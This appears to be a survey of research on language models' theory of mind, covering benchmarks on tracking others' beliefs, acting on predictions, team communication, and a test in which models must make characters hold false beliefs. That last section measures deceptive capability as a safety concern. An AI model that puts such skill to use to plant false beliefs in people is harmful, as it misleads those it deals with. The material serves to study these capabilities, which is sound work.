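The 2026 rerun of the *FANToM* conversations used 174 of the 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 got every required question right in 67.4% of sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each did so in more than 60%. People in the original study did so in 87.5%.

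GPT-4's best score in 2023 was 26.6%, which Kim and colleagues reported when it reasoned step by step. This is higher than the figure given in the rerun and is a better comparison for today's reasoning models, which still show a large improvement over it.

The human figure is rough because student volunteers attempted only 32 sets. They solved 28 (87.5%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions that counted towards the models' scores. The gap between the students and the models is probably real, but it could be much smaller than 20 points.

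The models sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what participants knew. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about it. In another, GPT-5.5 was too cautious about what a participant knew, although he had been present when someone else made the information clear. Kim and colleagues saw signs of a trade-off between these errors in 2023. When models listed who knew something, step-by-step reasoning made them less likely to include people who didn't know it, but made most models more likely to leave out people who did.

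At least one answer in the benchmark is doubtful. Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know the tradition. The model answered that he thinks she knows it, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

### Why the studies disagree

The models' age explains little. GPT-5.4 scored only 61% on the stories, while the older GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% on both tasks about B in the room game. GPT-4o scored 90% on one of those tasks and 49% on the stories.

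Length isn't the main reason either. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on several older benchmarks, where it scored 90% on stories of about 40 words and 76% on texts averaging 537 words. Both scores were higher than the one on their own 93-word stories. Length can still matter within a test, since Kim and colleagues found that models did worse with a full conversation than with only the relevant part.

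The studies also seem to disagree about written reasoning, but they made different comparisons. Ackerman compared some reasoning with none. Yang and colleagues asked every model to write out some reasoning, so they compared shorter reasoning with longer. They found no clear benefit from more of it, with GPT-5 scoring 57% on its low setting and 58% on its high one. Both results can be right if a few written steps help a lot and further steps help only when the model is considering the right thing.

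The prompts probably matter more. Ackerman's rules state that players outside the room don't know what happens inside, and the payoffs depend on who needs information. *FANToM* asks directly who knows what. Yang and colleagues ask only what a character will do, so the model has to infer that the character's knowledge matters. When they told the models to pay attention to what the character knows, accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. The reminder in Ackerman's control experiment may have worked the same way.

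That 85% is still below the 92% that people scored without the reminder. But the human score comes from two people who answered 50 questions each, so the remaining gap is uncertain. It is clearer that many of these models needed a prompt to consider what Mark can see, whereas a person reading about Mark and his dog usually does so without being told.

*FANToM*'s strict measure makes its results look worse than the others because it is all-or-nothing, like the PBI score. A model that got each of the five types of question right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of the sets, close to GPT-5.5's score. The room game scores each action separately, so the same error rate would give a score of 92%.

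## From a correct answer to a useful action

Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states far better than it predicted their behaviour, and they tried to narrow the gap. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, which suggests that it had often failed to use something it could work out. Giving it a solved example from a similar story instead raised the score to 66.0%, but its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. All three models in the study are small, so the gap may be different in larger ones.

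These questions are about what somebody else will do. A model that works in a team must also choose its own actions, as in the room game, where it could ask, tell or pass.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they test only what they call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They distinguish this from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. By this definition, even the intention questions in *ToM-SSI* test only literal theory of mind, because the model predicts A2's move but does not make one itself.

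With people, a test of prediction is usually enough, since we expect someone who can predict a partner to make use of the prediction. Riemer and colleagues showed that this doesn't hold for language models by having them play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured play by regret:

regret per round = (best possible reward − reward earned) / number of rounds

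Perfect play has a regret of 0, and choosing at random has a regret of about 1.

| Player | Predicted partner's move | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 correctly predicted rock but still played almost at random. The newer Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt stated its partner's actual next move, so bad predictions weren't its only obstacle either.

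DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, instead played very well but predicted badly. Riemer and colleagues take this as further evidence that neither ability implies the other. The model did not play well with a partner that adapted to its moves, and its regret rose to 0.91.

Riemer and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that choosing each move a third of the time is the safest policy against an unknown opponent. They reply that language models mostly deal with particular people, who rarely play perfectly, and should adapt to them. Another is that prediction is enough when a person makes the final decision. They accept this for some uses, but point out that developers must also decide how much a model may do on its own, and a prediction score is a poor guide to that decision.

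Another objection is that the experiment involves very little theory of mind. A program that counts past moves can predict that a partner who always plays rock will play it again, without modeling what the partner knows or wants. The results show a gap between predicting a partner's move and acting on that prediction, but testing whether the same gap exists for beliefs requires agents that know different things.

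*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 household tasks with private information and limits on messages. It scores whether the team finishes each task and whether its members can answer questions about what the others know. On the hard half of the tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts, although they averaged 45.0% on the questions.

The hard tasks came from a generator that worked mostly from examples current models had failed, so a low completion rate was partly intended. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro scored 39.2% at acting and 27.5% at answering, while o3 scored 12.5% at acting and 34.2% at answering. Which score is higher therefore depends on the model and the tasks.

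Juneja and colleagues also discarded any task that agents couldn't finish even when they had all the private information. A gridworld test could use the same check to remove scenes where agents fail because they can't find their way around.

### Five levels, each with its own checker

A failed task doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, so Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored five levels separately in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*. They adapted two existing tasks, one about household chores and one about scheduling meetings, by giving the people in them unequal information.

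| Level | What the model must produce | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| World | Where each object is, or what each calendar contains | Compares the answer with the true state |
| Access | What each person has seen, done or been told | Compares it with a log of observations and delivered messages |
| Belief | Where each person thinks the objects are, or what they think the calendars contain | Replays that person's evidence under fixed rules |
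| Decision | Where a person would go to fetch an object, or the cheapest schedule given what they know | Looks up the person's belief, or runs a solver on their version of the calendars |
| Execution | Instructions that get the chores done, or a schedule that works | Runs them in the simulated house or on the real calendars |

The teaching example for the household task shows how the first three levels differ. Alice and Bob are in a library with a book on a shelf. Alice goes to the study. Bob picks up the book and carries it there, and Alice sees him holding it. She returns to the library, and then Bob puts the book on a bench in the study.

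The world answer is that the book is now on the bench. The access answer for Alice lists both places where she has seen it, on the shelf and in Bob's hands. She believes Bob is still carrying it.

The model gets each question in a separate prompt, so a mistake at one level can't spread to the next. In some versions, the prompt also includes the correct answer to an earlier level. If that raises the score, the model was failing partly because of the earlier step.

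In the household setting, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 99.0% of the questions about the world correctly, but only 75.8% of those about access and 71.2% of those about beliefs. Supplying the access answers raised its belief score to 92.3%, so many of its belief errors came from misjudging who had seen what. It scored 91% on belief questions when the person's belief was still accurate, 64% when it was out of date and 48% when the person didn't know where the object was. In the last two cases, the model has to give an answer other than the object's actual location. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.4% on all three kinds of question.

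### Good beliefs and bad schedules

In the scheduling task, five people must fit five meetings into 16 time slots. Three people attend each meeting, so any two meetings share at least one person and need different slots. Each slot in a person's calendar is free, holds a commitment that can be moved for a stated penalty, or holds one that can't be moved.

Everyone first announces their calendar to the group. Two people then each learn that one of their movable commitments has become fixed. In the private version, both tell the same colleague and no one else. The model must find the cheapest schedule from each person's point of view.

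In one story, B has a commitment in slot 8 that can move at a cost of 1. The commitment then becomes fixed, and B tells only D. As far as A knows, the cheapest schedule still costs 14 and puts one of B's meetings in slot 8. That schedule is the right answer for A, even though it would fail in practice. It would be a mistake for B, who knows about the change and whose best option costs 15.

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, gave this schedule to both A and B. When asked about beliefs in a separate prompt, it wrongly answered that A knew B's slot was fixed, which contradicted the correct schedule it had given A.

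Yin and colleagues compared the two levels on 91 stories, or 455 individual points of view:

| Model | All beliefs right | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 455 (100%) | 309 (67.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 440 (96.7%) | 400 (87.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66 (14.5%) | 227 (49.9%) |

A belief answer counted as correct only if all 80 calendar entries were right. This strict scoring is necessary because most entries never change. In the private stories, copying the real calendars for everyone would get 98.5% of the entries right but give a fully correct answer for only 20% of the people.

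Much of the gap between Claude's 67.9% and a perfect score came from poor scheduling rather than a failure to use what it knew about others. On 67 stories where Yin and colleagues could compare several versions of the prompt, Claude found the best schedule 69% of the time unaided, 77% when the prompt stated each person's beliefs in words, and 84% when it gave them in symbols. With the beliefs in words, 43 of its 76 remaining errors were schedules that worked but were inefficient.

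The schedule score also depends very little on tracking what each person knows. A solver that gave everyone the best schedule for the real calendars would be right 96.1% of the time. News in these stories only removes options, so a schedule that fits the real calendars also fits the older versions people still have in mind, and is usually as good as any other for those versions. In the 19 cases where someone's outdated calendar allowed a better schedule, Claude found it 10 times and Gemini all 19 times. Those cases test perspective much better, but they come from only six scheduling problems.

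Beliefs matter more in the household task because the model can send someone to fetch an object only from where that person thinks it is. A simple script that followed people's beliefs finished 42 of 43 households, while one that used the objects' true locations finished 13. A script that had people explore first finished 39, so exploring can largely make up for not using what people already believe.

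Claude, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol each finished at least 37 of 40 households. Qwen3.5-9B finished only one, even when the prompt included everyone's correct beliefs. It used those beliefs to correctly answer 216 of 218 single questions about where a person would go. But in 35 of the 40 households it never gave anyone a job, and mostly sent people exploring instead.

A gridworld test could likewise supply answers in the prompt. In the design studio, one version of the prompt would state who heard each message, and another would state what everyone now knows. If a model still sent A2 to the wrong designer when the prompt stated what A2 knows, the error would come from how the model chose between designers. Yin and colleagues' 96.1% result also suggests that the test should include scenes where a plan that ignores perspective fails.

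### Making a character believe something

In NCP-ExploreToM, a test from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the model has to make a character hold a specified belief, rather than infer what a character believes as in the usual tests. The model can move objects, change their settings and direct characters in and out of rooms, but it can't tell the characters anything else. The characters always obey and notice everything that happens in their room.

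For example, suppose the goal is for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can send Olivia and the laptop to the break room, then send her to the cafeteria, and finally move the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop while she is watching, she will know that the laptop is no longer in the break room.

Slater and colleagues set 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital or a wedding reception, for 600 tasks in all. Some goals involve second-order beliefs, and some combine two or three simpler goals. In 440 tasks, at least one belief has to be false. These are the success rates, calculated from the published statistics:

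| Who acted | True beliefs only | At least one false belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 solved about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, though its lead came entirely from tasks involving false beliefs. The human score is a rough guide. The participants had all passed two practice tasks, but they were ordinary online recruits with one attempt at each task. They also used a drag-and-drop display, because an earlier group had done surprisingly badly with text.

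People and all the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for safety, since an agent that wants to manipulate someone will often need to produce a false belief. But GPT-5's gap was only eight points. The test also measures skill, not willingness, because the model was told which belief to produce.

The two small Haiku models from 2024 did about as well as people on the true-belief tasks but failed nearly every task with a false belief. This makes it less clear that the true-belief tasks need theory of mind, as Slater and colleagues argue they do because the model must make sure that characters see the right events. A model can probably do well on these tasks by letting everyone watch, whereas a false belief requires it to keep somebody from seeing something.

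Each task also had a question version, with a story that reached the same goal and questions about the result. On the false-belief goals, GPT-5 passed 76.8% of the question versions, close to its 79.5% for acting, but the tasks it passed often differed. It acted successfully in 82% of the tasks where it answered correctly and 73% of those where it didn't, so its answers only weakly predicted its actions. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 52% and 31%.

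Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at agentic tasks. Models may also benefit from choosing their own route to a goal, whereas in the question version they have to follow someone else's.

On a grid, the goal could be that Bob learns the Font Choice and Carla doesn't. The model would have to move Carla out of earshot before Ann speaks, and the program would check the result against its record of who knows what. A solver that ignores distance would fail whenever it let Carla overhear.

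### When a message fails

A team can fail even when its members have all the facts between them. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three possible causes: the message format leaves out something essential, the sender chooses the wrong facts, or the recipient misuses the right ones.

The tasks built to tell these apart let a program calculate the exact probability of each answer from any set of facts. In one task, a machine is equally likely to be faulty or fine, and three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors report a fault, the odds of a fault are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. An agent that receives all three readings and gives a very different figure has misused them.

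Sometimes the format is at fault. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both will say 50% whatever they have seen. Even a perfect reader can't do better than 50% from those reports, but the two connector types would settle the matter at once. Chu and Shen measure what the format costs like this:

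cost of the format = H(answer | reports) − H(answer | facts)

H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in nats. For the connectors, the loss is ln 2 − 0, or about 0.69 nats. In a harder version that also involved capacity and temperature, a team of Qwen3.5-27B agents was right in 44 of 60 cases when it combined probabilities and in all 60 when it shared the facts. The agents had reported their probabilities correctly, so the errors came from sharing probabilities instead of facts.

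Chu and Shen audited the messages to separate the senders' mistakes from the reader's. In this task, one agent has an error code, and another has a manual showing whether each code requires a repair. A third agent, the reader, decides what to do based on their messages. The audit checks whether the code and the matching manual entry reached the reader.

| Team | What reached the reader | Result | Main fault |
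|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, code holder speaks first | The code was missing in 32 of 50 cases | 35 of 50 right, including all 16 where the code and entry both arrived | Choice of message |
| Qwen3.5-27B, whole manual sent | The code and all 1,024 entries, every time | 22 of 25 right | Use of the message |

The second team's errors disappeared when the researchers let the reader reason at greater length with the same prompt, so the errors came from too little reasoning rather than missing information.

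Some failures involve both sender and reader. Qwen3.5-9B made 18 errors in the versions where agents spoke in turn, and in all of them the code never reached the reader. Without the code, the reader should have said 50%, but in 17 of the 18 it was completely certain of a wrong answer.

Asking the model for exact probabilities would fix a weakness in the uncertain-message task of *ToM-SSI*, which accepts either piece of information as the answer to what Carla thinks Ann told Bob. The right answer would be 50% for Font Choice and 50% for Colour Palette. A model that wrongly assumed Carla had heard the message would assign 100% to Font Choice and lose points.

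An audit would be most useful in a grid game where models choose their own messages. If Ann repeats the Page Size to Bob, who already knows it, she has chosen a bad message. If she tells him the Font Choice while he is in range and he still looks for it elsewhere, Bob has made the mistake.
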